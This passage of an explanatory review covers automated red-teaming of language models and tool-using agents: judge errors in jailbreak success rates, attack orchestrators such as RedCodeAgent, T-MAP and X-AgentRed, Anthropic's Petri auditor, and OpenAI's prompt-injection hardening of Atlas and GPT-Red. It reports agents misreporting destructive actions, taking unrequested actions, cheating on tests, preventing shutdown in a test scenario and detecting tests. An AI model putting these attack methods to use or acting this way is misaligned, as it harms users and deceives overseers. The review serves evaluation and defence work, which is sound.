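| 90%, DeepSeek-R1 as attacker | 70 requests | One top score in 90 replies |
| 2.86%, Claude 4 Sonnet as target | 70 requests | One top score in 40 replies |
| 85%, Llama Scout | 674 attacks | A score of at least 0.3 |
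| 59.5%, Llama Scout | 674 attacks | The label "jailbreak" |
| 89%, Generation Exploitation | 100 requests | Success by the best of 392 replies |

The choice of goals can also distort a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in the political category of a well-known test set, all of which supposedly broke OpenAI's usage policy. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for one request, would be borderline for seven and would be allowed for two. Answering the allowed requests raises the success rate without breaking the policy.

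### How a judge works, and how it errs

A judge model compares the target's reply with a written description of success. It can mistakenly count a harmless reply as a success or miss a real success.

Suppose an orchestrator makes 1,000 attempts and 10 of them succeed. A judge that detects 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures will flag 9 of the 10 successes and about 49 of the 990 failures. The report will then show about 58 successes, a rate of 5.8%, when the true rate is 1%. Only about 15% of the flagged attempts are real successes.

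With a true success rate *p*, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the judge on average reports

*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

If 500 of the 1,000 attempts had succeeded, the same judge would report 475 successes, and 95% of those would be real. False alarms therefore distort the results most when real successes are rare, as they usually are against a well-defended target.

A comparison between two systems can be unfair even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on each system truly succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The attacks appear to succeed 60% of the time on the first system and 46% on the second, because the judge counts more failed attacks as successes on the first and misses more real successes on the second. As evidence that such differences occur in practice, they cite an earlier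 paper in which two judges often mistook a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

Kour and colleagues tried a scoring model that was given only the harmful objective and the last exchange. It wrongly gave high harm scores to conversations that ended with the user saying thank you and the assistant acknowledging it.

Researchers can estimate both error rates by having people label a sample. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on long jailbreak conversations, compared three judge models against labels that two doctoral students in cybersecurity gave to 279 conversations. The best judge had an F1 score of 86%, and the other two had 66% and 62%. F1 combines the share of flagged conversations that were real violations with the share of violations the judge caught. The choice of judge could therefore change the results substantially.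 The paper puts false alarms at about 12% and misses at about 15%, and derives an error margin of about 2.5 percentage points for the success rate. By the formula above, that margin holds only if the true rate is between roughly 35% and 54%. If the true rate were 10%, the measured success rate would be about 19%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the largest check of judges considered here, with 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. The researchers tested four judges built for safety work on a subset split equally between harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was in the mid-fifties. They would be right much more often over a complete run, because the sample included only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged, which left out ordinary refusals that are easy to classify.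 The result still matters because the flagged replies are the ones counted as successes in a success rate.

Using a panel of judges does not always prevent errors, since on some kinds of request the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Hagendorff and colleagues used a panel of three. Their judges ranked the replies by severity in much the same way (reliability of 0.883 out of 1) but agreed only moderately on the exact score (kappa of 0.516, where 0 means no better than chance). The exact score matters because the headline figure counts only replies that scored 5. The researchers also scored 100 random replies themselves, and their averages closely matched the judges' averages. But if only 2% to 8% of replies reach the top score, a random sample of 100 contains only a handful of them.

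### Why a search finds the judge's mistakes

If a goal is impossible, every success the judge reports is a false alarm. Suppose each run stops at the first reported success or after 50 attempts. With a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt and independent errors, about 92% of runs (1 − 0.95^50) would be recorded as reaching the impossible goal.

This happens without any learning. If the orchestrator also builds on its highest-scoring prompts, it is just as likely to keep a prompt that the judge wrongly scored as a success as one that worked, because the scores don't distinguish them. The next round will then contain more prompts like the wrongly scored one, even if the orchestrator isn't targeting the judge's errors.

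*A Coin Flip for Safety* tests several attacks, including Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to a prompt, up to 10,000 times per request, and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the share of flagged replies that people had confirmed as harmful. Human raters didn't find the replies consistently more harmful as the attacks went on.

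False alarms probably don't explain most of the 97.14%. Claude 4 Sonnet's 40 replies per request produced a top score on only two of the 70 requests. If both were false alarms and the same error rate applied to all 360 replies per request, false alarms would produce a top score on about 23% of the requests. The real share could be higher, because the error rate probably varies: a long, half-compliant answer is harder to judge than a plain refusal. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also among the nine targets, so they graded their own replies.

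Using one judge to steer the search and another to give the final verdict helps only if the two make different mistakes. A stricter test can also help, but it misses some real successes. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) replaces the single open-ended verdict with several simpler tasks designed to avoid false alarms. The researchers found that reported success rates can depend more on the judge than on the attack, although they tested only small models and single replies.

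### What people and programs can check

In the example with 1,000 attempts, a person could find nine of the ten real successes by reading the 58 or so flagged replies, about 6% of the total, but would not find the one that the judge missed. To estimate how many successes a judge misses, the tester also has to read a sample of the replies it did not flag, and that sample must be large when successes are rare.

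It also helps to continue the search after the first flagged reply. If 15% of flagged replies are real successes, a single one is weak evidence that the goal was reached. Ten flagged replies have about an 80% chance of including at least one real success if the judge's errors are independent, but the judge may well make the same error on similar replies.

Dreadnode's software lets a tester reclassify any finding and then recalculates the rates. Dheekonda and colleagues give the example of a judge recording a full jailbreak when the reply complied only in part. Hagendorff and colleagues decided against having people score all 25,200 replies because many were violent or otherwise disturbing.

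People can also misjudge replies, and they often can't tell whether harmful instructions would work. The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* record whether the model was willing to comply, so code that would never run could still count as harmful. Hagendorff and colleagues checked some answers for accuracy but couldn't check them all, so their top score means only that a reply looked usable.

When a program checks the result directly, as in the email test, the assistant's wording doesn't affect the verdict. False alarms should then be too rare to add up over hundreds of attempts, and an orchestrator can't raise its score by writing prompts that merely draw alarming replies. But the program finds only the outcomes the tester thought to look for. If the assistant had put the file in a public folder instead, the mailbox check would have recorded the attack as a failure.

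## Driving an agent that can use tools

A judge that reads only an agent's replies can miss an attack that succeeded or count one that failed. For example, the email assistant might send the private file, then notice the company's rule and reply that it can't share private files. The judge could mistake that reply for a refusal. The assistant might also say it has sent the file when the mail server rejected the message, which could lead the judge to record a successful attack.

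Agents often accept a harmful request but fail to carry it out. In *RedCodeAgent*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) gave risky coding tasks to MetaGPT, a system in which several language-model agents write software together. MetaGPT refused 2.47% of the tasks and completed 24.98%. It neither refused nor completed the remaining 73% or so. A judge that counted every non-refusal as a success would have reported a success rate of about 97.5%.

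An agent's account of its own actions can also be false. In *X-AgentRed*, Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated test in which a user asked an agent to delete one practice item. The agent couldn't find it, permanently deleted an unrelated comment from a production record and reported this as the requested deletion. The judges in their experiments therefore rely on tool results and the recorded state of the services, and ignore an agent's claim that an action was safe or authorised.

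### What a trajectory records

The notation in *T-MAP* (2026), a paper on testing agents, makes the order of events explicit. Given a prompt *x*, the agent takes up to *K* steps, and its trajectory is the list

*h*(*x*) = (*r*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁), (*r*₂, *a*₂, *o*₂), …, (*r_K*, *a_K*, *o_K*)

At step *k*, *r_k* is the agent's reasoning, *a_k* is its action (a tool call) and *o_k* is the observation, the result that comes back. They arise in this order:

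*r_k* ~ *p_θ*(· | *h_k*(*x*))

*a_k* ~ *p_θ*(· | *r_k*, *h_k*(*x*))

*o_k* = Env(*a_k*)

Here *p_θ* is the agent's model, and *h_k*(*x*) is the history so far: the prompt and all the reasoning, actions and observations before step *k*. The sign ~ means that the model draws its output from a range of possible outputs. At each step, the model reads the history, writes some reasoning, and chooses an action based on both. The environment carries out the action and returns a result, which joins the history for the next step. The last line is slightly simplified, because the result in a real environment also depends on earlier actions, such as deleting a file.

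A jailbreak enters this process through *x*, while an indirect prompt injection enters through one of the observations, such as the text of an email. Only the actions have outside effects. An orchestrator that can read the whole list can detect where an attempt failed, for instance at a missing permission or a wrong file name, even if the agent's final reply omits it.

### Five permitted calls that break a rule

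Jung and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who asks an agent to email the week's report to a client contact named in a shared document. The agent makes five tool calls, all of which it has permission to make, and an internal report leaves the company. In their version, someone has manipulated a link between the services. A plain mistake can have the same result, as in this variant:

| Step | Tool call | Why the company allows it | Result |
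|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the shared document | The user has access to it | The client contact's name |
| 2 | Look up the contact | All staff may use the address book | An outside email address |
| 3 | List the reports folder | The user has access to it | Two reports for the week, one labelled "internal" |
| 4 | Export a report as a PDF | The user may export either one | The internal report, in a file without the label |
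| 5 | Email the PDF | The address belongs to a current client | The internal report reaches the client |

The company prohibits sending internal reports outside, but no single call breaks that rule. At step 5, the address is approved and the file is an ordinary PDF, so the message passes a permission check. To block it, the check would need to trace the file to a document that carried the internal label at step 3. The tool names aren't enough to identify the violation either, since the same five calls in the same order are harmless if the agent exports the other report. A judge needs the rule, the values in each call, and the results.

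The final reply would probably be "I've sent this week's report", which is true.

### RedCodeAgent: checking what the code did

A code agent writes programs and runs them, so a tester can examine the effects. For their main set of 810 tasks, Guo and colleagues ran the target's code in a Docker container, an isolated environment on the tester's own machine, and wrote scripts to check the outcome. If the task is to delete a protected file, the script checks whether the file is still there. It returns a verdict of refusal, failed execution or success, along with a reason, such as "the file still exists". The orchestrator receives the reason before its next attempt, and Guo and colleagues found that this helped keep its attempts focused on the goal.

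The orchestrator, which runs on GPT-4o-mini, has a memory and a toolbox. The memory starts empty and stores successful attacks. For each new task, a search retrieves the three most similar attacks, favoring short ones. The orchestrator then either sends a prompt to the target or first calls a tool to revise it. One tool suggests different code for the same function, and four others are published jailbreak methods. Each task is limited to 35 iterations.

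The table gives results for OpenCodeInterpreter, an open-source code agent, on the 810 tasks. The last column is what remains after successes and refusals.

| Method | Harm carried out | Refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 55.46% | 14.70% | 29.84% |
| Advprompter, a jailbreak method | 46.42% | 14.57% | 39.01% |
| Advprompter, up to three rounds | 58.15% | 12.72% | 29.13% |
| GCG, a jailbreak method | 54.69% | 12.84% | 32.47% |
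| GCG, up to three rounds | 59.14% | 9.14% | 31.72% |
| RedCodeAgent | 72.47% | 7.53% | 20.00% |

Plain requests already worked more than half the time, so the orchestrator added 17 points to a high baseline. A single round of Advprompter left the refusal rate almost unchanged but lowered the success rate by nine points. Guo and colleagues point out that such methods are designed to prevent a refusal, while an attack on a code agent also needs code that runs and does what the attacker intended. A prompt that avoids a refusal can therefore still cause the agent to fail at the task.

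The comparison with retries is slightly uneven, because the older methods had three rounds and RedCodeAgent had up to 35 iterations. But 91.1% of RedCodeAgent's successes took at most four steps, counting both tool calls and queries to the target, so the larger budget probably explains little of the gap. RedCodeAgent succeeded on 587 tasks, including 82 where every other method failed. At least one simpler method also succeeded on each of the other 505.

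The gains were smaller on two commercial coding assistants, where success rose from 62.60% to 72.72% on Cursor and from 60.98% to 69.88% on Codeium. On MetaGPT it rose from 24.98% to 45.62%. These results are from 2025, and the products have changed a great deal since. The tests also assume that the agent runs code without asking a person first.

The most dramatic result has weaker evidence. OpenCodeInterpreter's rate rose from 9.38% to 59.11% on 160 requests for malicious programs, but a language model graded that code. For a third set of requests, the researchers searched the replies for keywords. Only the 810 tasks had scripts that checked what the code had done.

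### T-MAP: using the trajectory to search

RedCodeAgent takes its goals from a fixed list. T-MAP, which researchers at KAIST, UCLA and the company DeepAuto.ai published in March 2026, looks for as many different kinds of attack as it can. Its archive is a grid of eight kinds of harm by eight styles of attack. Each of the 64 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination and the prompt's trajectory.

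In each round, the program picks one cell that has had success and another at random. One model reads both trajectories and notes why the first attack worked and why the second fell short. Another model uses these notes to write a new prompt for the second cell. The target runs it, and a judge grades the trajectory on four levels: no tool calls, tool calls that end in errors, partial completion, and full completion of the harmful task. The new prompt replaces the old one if it does better.

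T-MAP also keeps a map of tool calls. For every pair of tools that an agent has used in succession, the map records how often the transition worked or failed, and why. The model that writes prompts can then avoid asking for sequences that keep producing errors.

The main tests used GPT-5-mini as the target, with five sets of tools: code execution, Slack, Gmail, web browsing and files. The tools used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. T-MAP and the three search-based baselines each had 300 prompts per tool set, or about five per cell. The simplest baseline wrote one prompt per cell.

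| Method | What it uses to write the next prompt | Cells ending in refusal | Cells with a completed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell | Nothing | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| Fresh prompts, repeated | Nothing | 63.1% | 10.0% |
| Refinement | The cell's own trajectory | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Ordinary evolution | A successful prompt from another cell | 23.1% | 32.5% |
| T-MAP | Both trajectories and the map of tool calls | 12.5% | 57.8% |

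The second row is the kind of control PAIR lacked, with the same number of tries but no feedback. More tries alone raised the completion rate from 1.9% to 10.0%, so most of the remaining gain comes from what the search learned. Reading its own failures helped only a little, and borrowing from successes elsewhere helped much more. Combining those successes with the trajectories helped most.

The gap between avoiding refusal and completing the attack was widest for Gmail. Ordinary evolution met refusal in only 20.3% of the Gmail cells but completed the attack in 10.9%, while T-MAP completed it in 46.9%. When the researchers removed the map of tool calls, the average completion rate over all five tool sets fell from 58.40% to 45.71%, and the share of attacks that ended in errors nearly doubled. Removing the comparison of trajectories mainly increased refusals.

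The 57.8% is a share of cells, counting only the best prompt in each, so it is a poor guide to how often a single prompt works. One model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the prompts, analysed the failures and graded the results. Its grades correlated well with people's on 96 trajectories (0.83, where 1 is perfect), but those were sampled evenly across the four levels. The archive keeps whatever the judge scores highest, so prompts that the judge overrates tend to stay in it. The sandbox also lacked the permission checks and user confirmations that many companies add, and the researchers warn that their rates may not hold in practice.

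In further tests with the code-running tools, T-MAP had a higher completion rate than the other two methods on all nine target models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still refused relatively often, while Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 complied more readily. Attacks that had worked on GPT-5.2 also worked on most of the other models when the researchers allowed five runs each. T-MAP leaves its attacking model unchanged and only adds to the record. A developer can instead train the attacking model, as OpenAI did for its Atlas browser.

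### X-AgentRed: harm from ordinary requests

In the RedCodeAgent and T-MAP tests, the user intends the harm. Jung and colleagues at Meta instead look for harm that results from ordinary requests, like the one for the weekly report. Their simulated setting has 30 services with 914 tools, which allows about 640 trillion sequences of five tool calls. Earlier methods had a language model suggest which sequences to test, but Jung and colleagues suspected that models keep suggesting familiar ones.

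X-AgentRed narrows the choice of tool sequences with a graph that links tools. A model describes what each tool needs before it can run, what it changes and what harm it might enable. A link goes from one tool to another if the first can supply something the second needs. For example, creating a document can supply what a sharing tool needs, but reading a document doesn't give permission to share it. The graph has 29,367 links, about 3.5% of the possible ordered pairs. If the links were spread evenly, the graph would still allow roughly a billion sequences of five tools.

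To build a test, the program picks a harm, finds a tool that could cause it and walks backward along the links at random, for up to twelve steps in all. Claude Opus 4.8, the orchestrator, turns the sequence into a scenario with a harmless request, a starting state for the services and something that could make the request go wrong. The target gets the request and access to the services, but isn't told which harm is being tested. If harm follows, the program swaps the less important tools for their neighbours in the graph and tries again. If the target gets stuck, the orchestrator works out what was missing and rebuilds the earlier steps.

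In one scenario, the user asked an agent to settle a customer's billing dispute and send a summary to the billing team. The agent collected details from the payment, order and ticket systems and posted them to a chat channel that an outside collections company could read.

Jung and colleagues ran 250 scenarios per target and compared the results with those of two earlier methods. STAC builds chains of individually harmless tool calls, and TRACE splits a harmful task into smaller ones. A scenario counted only if two judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both found real harm, a plausible cause and no improper request from the user. The last column shows what X-AgentRed's rate would have been if one judge's approval had been enough.

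| Target | TRACE | STAC | X-AgentRed | X-AgentRed, either judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.4% | 14.0% | 19.6% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.0% | 9.6% | 18.0% | 33.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 6.0% | 12.4% | 31.6% | 60.8% |
| Average | 2.7% | 10.5% | 19.2% | 43.1% |

X-AgentRed found harmful behavior more often than either baseline, STAC or TRACE, on all four targets. The paper's headline figures, 1.77 times STAC's success rate and 10.36 times TRACE's, are averages of the ratios for each target. The TRACE figure is high largely because TRACE succeeded in only one of 250 scenarios against Claude Opus 4.8. Dividing total successes instead gives ratios of 1.83 for STAC and 7.1 for TRACE.

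The judges disagreed a lot, even though they could read complete trajectories. Each was more lenient than the other towards the target from its own developer. When the target was GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 reported harm in 46.0% of scenarios and GPT-5.6 Sol in 23.6%. When the target was Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 reported harm in 16.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.6%. Four targets are too few to establish favouritism, but requiring both judges to agree was a sensible precaution.

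"Ordinary requests" also needs a qualification, because the orchestrator followed the opening request with further messages, adapting them to the agent's responses until harm occurred or the turns ran out. Both judges saw evidence of harm in the opening turn in only 11 of the 1,000 scenarios, compared with 192 by the end. Jung and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the follow-ups, since a long task may need several turns. Still, a real user wouldn't be steering towards an accident, so the 19.2% measures how well the search finds weaknesses and shouldn't be read as the accident rate in daily use.

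Evidence that the search improves over time is mixed. Variations on successful scenarios caused harm 27.7% of the time, compared with 18.0% for random ones, but a search that starts from known successes should do better anyway. The average rate across targets did not rise steadily over five rounds: it was 16.5%, 24%, 16%, 19% and 20.5%.

### Petri: an auditor that plays the user and the world

X-AgentRed's services exist only as text that a model generates. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source tool for finding many kinds of worrying behaviour, including deception and interference with oversight, takes this further. A researcher writes a "seed instruction", a few sentences that describe a situation and what to look for. An auditor model, the orchestrator, then invents the details. It can write the target's system prompt, make up tools and play the user. When the target calls a tool,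 the auditor writes the result. In T-MAP's notation, it supplies both *x* and every *o_k*. It can also roll the conversation back and try another branch. A judge model then scores the transcript on a list of behaviours.

A researcher can simulate a hospital or a bank this way without building any software, but the auditor's mistakes affect the results. Early versions of the auditor asked leading questions and invented tools with vague names. In tests of whether an agent would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, the auditor sometimes asked whether any authorities ought to know, so the test measured obedience instead. Some targets also reported plainly harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models respond partly to narrative patterns.

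Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) compared models using 181 seeds, two auditors and three judges. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting them when questioned. Scores run from 0 to 1 and depend on how many seeds could bring out a given behaviour at all, so they aren't success rates, and only differences between models mean much. Newer models have since replaced the leaders, so the ranking only reflects early 2026.

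Anthropic used its own tool, Petri, to test its models alongside competitors'. In May 2026, it gave Petri to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, and said it wanted outsiders to see the results as neutral (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Petri 3.0, released at the same time, separates the auditor's code from the target's so that testers can change either one.

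*AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) used Petri to test whether tools make a model easier to jailbreak. Dou and Yang ran three attack methods on 200 harmful requests, with and without simulated tools. With tools, ActorAttack's success rate rose from 51.0% to 56.0%, but Crescendo's fell from 91.0% to 78.0% and X-Teaming's from 76.0% to 55.5%. They suggest that tool calls interrupt the gradual build-up that Crescendo and X-Teaming rely on. They didn't test that explanation, and the only target was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that the tools may have distracted. Still, the results show that testing a model without tools can be a poor guide to how easily it can be jailbroken with them.

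### Simulated tools, sandboxes and live systems

A tester has to choose what stands behind the tool calls:

| Environment | Cost | Realism | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools (Petri, X-AgentRed) | Low, since a written description is enough | Results can contradict each other or differ from what a real service would return | The target's tool calls have no outside effect |
| Real tools in a sandbox (RedCodeAgent, T-MAP) | Higher, since someone must set up the tools and prepare data and checks | Real errors and side effects, but invented data and often fewer safeguards | Small as long as the isolation holds |
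| A live system | Highest, with permission, monitoring and clean-up | The agent, data and safeguards that people actually use | Real messages, deletions and bills |

Simulated tools can bias a test result in either direction. If the simulator accepts a call that a real service would block, the target agent seems more dangerous than it is. If a tool result looks fake, the agent may detect the test and behave better than usual.

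Recent models often notice that they are being tested. To make this less likely, Anthropic rewrote Petri's seeds and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor before the target sees them. Together, these changes cut how often Claude models voiced suspicion of a test by a median of 47.3%, though this figure doesn't capture suspicion they left unvoiced. The changes also made opportunities to misbehave come later and stand out less, so some targets missed them and got good scores without having turned any down.

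*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses a stricter measure. A judge model saw one test transcript and one from real use, and had to pick out the test. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would be wrong half the time. With standard Petri, the judge was wrong 4.6% of the time, and giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised this to 32.8%. In these tests, the target had to fix a program that could pass only if the target cheated. The added realism made no significant difference to how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Kissane and colleagues call this result preliminary, since a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it.

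A scenario can be recognizable as a test however realistic its tools look. In one where a model could prevent its own shutdown, the figure stayed near zero even with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they involved harmful requests. If targets make the same mistake, some of the caution they show in tests may carry over to real use.

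Dish, an add-on to Petri, makes the test environment more realistic by running the target inside an actual coding product, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, with the product's own system prompt and tool definitions. But as Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains, the auditor still writes the results of most tool calls, and only a few planning tools run. Dish can therefore show that an agent tried to delete a file, but not whether the command would have worked.

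It makes sense for a company with an email assistant to start with simulated tools, which can turn up hundreds of candidate failures with little effort. The company can then repeat the promising ones in a sandbox where a program checks the outcome. A live test with dummy files can settle the few remaining questions, such as whether the company's mail filter would have stopped the message. However, some tests meant to stay in a sandbox have reached real systems.

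## From a found weakness to a repaired agent

The company with the email assistant can repair a weakness by rewording the rule in the system prompt, adding a filter that scans incoming text, or having code block any private attachment addressed to an outsider. A developer that controls the model can also retrain it on the attacks that worked. OpenAI combined retraining with changes to the surrounding safeguards for the agent in its Atlas web browser, as it describes in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

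### How OpenAI repaired Atlas

The Atlas agent reads web pages, clicks, and types in the user's browser, often while the user is logged in to email or a bank. That makes it a valuable target for prompt injection, so OpenAI built an orchestrator to find these attacks before outsiders did.

The orchestrator proposes an injection meant to make the agent do something the user never asked for, such as sending a particular email. It passes the text to a simulator, which runs the agent as if it had come across the injection during an ordinary task. The simulator returns the agent's full reasoning and all its actions. The orchestrator uses them to revise the injection, and it can revise and rerun several times before committing to a final version.

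OpenAI trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions, receives a score for the outcome, and gradually becomes more likely to repeat the choices that led to high scores. This method suits the problem because it needs only the final result. An injection may need the agent to take dozens of steps before any money moves or email goes out, and nobody can say in advance which wording will lead there. The orchestrator can also see from the simulator's traces how far a failed attempt got.

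In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read an email that the orchestrator had planted and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI reports that the orchestrator also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports.

A successful attack leads to two kinds of repair. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent's model on the attacks that currently work, teaching it to ignore the planted instructions and finish the user's task. It also reads the trajectories for weaknesses outside the model, such as in the monitoring or the safety instructions the model receives with each task. By the time of the post, OpenAI had released a retrained model to all Atlas users. OpenAI says it can use the same process for attacks seen in real use.

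The post describes a working process but doesn't report how much it reduced successful attacks on Atlas, how many attacks the orchestrator found, or whether the retrained agent became worse at ordinary work. Anthropic did publish a measured reduction for its own browser extension, using an adaptive attacker with 100 tries per environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. That attacker combined techniques already known to work, so the result is weaker evidence about new ones.

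### Why fixed prompts make a defence look strong

Even a measured reduction can mislead if the test uses the wrong attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Some of the defences added instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on examples of attacks, some put a filter around it, and some relied on a check that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose from four kinds of attack. Two were their reinforcement-learning attack and their search. The third was gradient methods, which use a model's internal calculations to find changes to a text that would help the attack. The fourth was attacks by people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online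 competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Three of the defences only change the prompt, and two of these are meant to stop prompt injections. One marks off parts of the text with special symbols, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. Attack success rates were as low as about 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attack text but above 95% with the adaptive search.

A fixed prompt tests whether a defence stops that prompt. The defence's designers may have seen it or similar prompts while building the defence, and a small change to the model's instructions may be enough to stop it. An attacker who gets a refusal will try something else, and the fixed test doesn't measure whether the defence stops later attempts. A low score can also come from an attack that was weak to begin with. The fixed text never worked on GPT-5 Mini even without a defence, so a score of 0% with a defence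 would not show whether the defence worked.

The contrast between 1% and 95% is real, but it varies a lot with the model underneath. The results by model for the defence that marks off text show this:

| Model | Fixed text, no defence | Fixed text, with defence | Search, no defence | Search, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
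| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |

The 1% is for MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to resist injections, so that training probably explains most of the low score. On GPT-5 Mini, the search's success rate fell from 75% without the defence to 47% with it. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences add no robustness, which fits the other three models better than GPT-5 Mini. But results vary a lot between runs of the search, and each scenario had only one run, so the drop may partly be chance.

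On 29 scenarios that both the human competitors and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search had one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

A repair can also stop attacks by making the agent less useful. Of the four filters tested, PIGuard held out best, with the search reaching a 71% success rate against it on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the agent completed only 39% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with PIGuard, down from 74%. A tester who reports only the attack success rate would miss that drop.

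### Training on attacks that worked

Three of the twelve broken defences trained a model on successful attacks, which seems a more thorough repair than adding a filter. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search reached 96%. The other two, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tested.

All three had learned from attacks collected or generated in advance. Nasr and colleagues compare them with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of manipulated images also failed to protect against new ones. Generating fresh attacks against the current version of the classifier throughout training did help, but it protected only against the kinds of attack included in training.

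The Atlas process is closer to this approach, because OpenAI keeps training new versions against its best current attacker. It went further with a larger successor, which it announced in July 2026 in *GPT-Red* (2026). GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which the attacking model and a varied group of defending models train at the same time. It earned a reward for a successful attack, while the defenders earned theirs for resisting the attack and completing the original task, so they couldn't do well by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards and GPT-Red had to find new ones.

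GPT-5.6 was apparently not one of those defenders, because OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to write injections for GPT-5.6's training. If GPT-Red no longer learned during that stage, GPT-5.6 trained against a strong attacker that couldn't develop new methods in response to GPT-5.6's improvements.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, the kind that a user types. The largest gain would be expected on these attacks, since GPT-Red supplied the training attacks. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a class of attack that could succeed at least 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but succeeds less than 10% of the time against Sol. A rate near 10% would still be high for a weakness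 that the developer already knew about. OpenAI found no loss in general abilities and says that the model doesn't simply refuse more.

A model trained against GPT-Red learns little about resisting attacks that GPT-Red rarely produces. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and limited in its use of injections hidden in images.

### Measured robustness in late 2026

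A tester needs attacks from another source to check whether training against one attacker helps against others. Gray Swan, a security company, provides a fixed set of curated injections for agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. Anthropic and OpenAI report the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios. The figures for Claude Opus 5 are from Anthropic's report, as excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and those for GPT-6 Astra are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

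| Test | Earlier model | Later model | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, 15 attempts | GPT-5.5: 20.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% | Anthropic |
| Gray Swan, 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Gray Swan, 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, per query | Apparently GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% | OpenAI |

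The first row is the most awkward for OpenAI. It had trained GPT-5.6 with the finished GPT-Red, yet Sol did hardly better than GPT-5.5 on Gray Swan's attacks. OpenAI's most striking results for Sol concerned direct injections, whereas Gray Swan tests indirect ones, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other, but they do suggest that the gains carried over poorly to indirect injections. OpenAI's claim that each GPT release has become more robust also depends on the test. VentureBeat notes that on a different injection benchmark, the company's own robustness score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5.

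GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 after more training of the same kind, improved on both tests. Its failures fell about eighteenfold against GPT-Red and about threefold on Gray Swan's set. The tests use different units, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable, but they are consistent with training against GPT-Red helping somewhat less against other attackers than against GPT-Red itself. The success rate of Gray Swan's attacks also suggests this. It reached 8.5%, whereas a failure rate of 0.21% per query would give an attacker at most about a 3% chance of success in 15 independent tries.

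OpenAI can't credit all of the threefold gain to the training, because Astra is also a more capable model in general and OpenAI tested a version with safeguards enabled. The jailbreak tests in the same system card separate these causes a little better. Half of the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and OpenAI also used adaptive attackers quite unlike those from training. Astra also did better than earlier models against these attacks.

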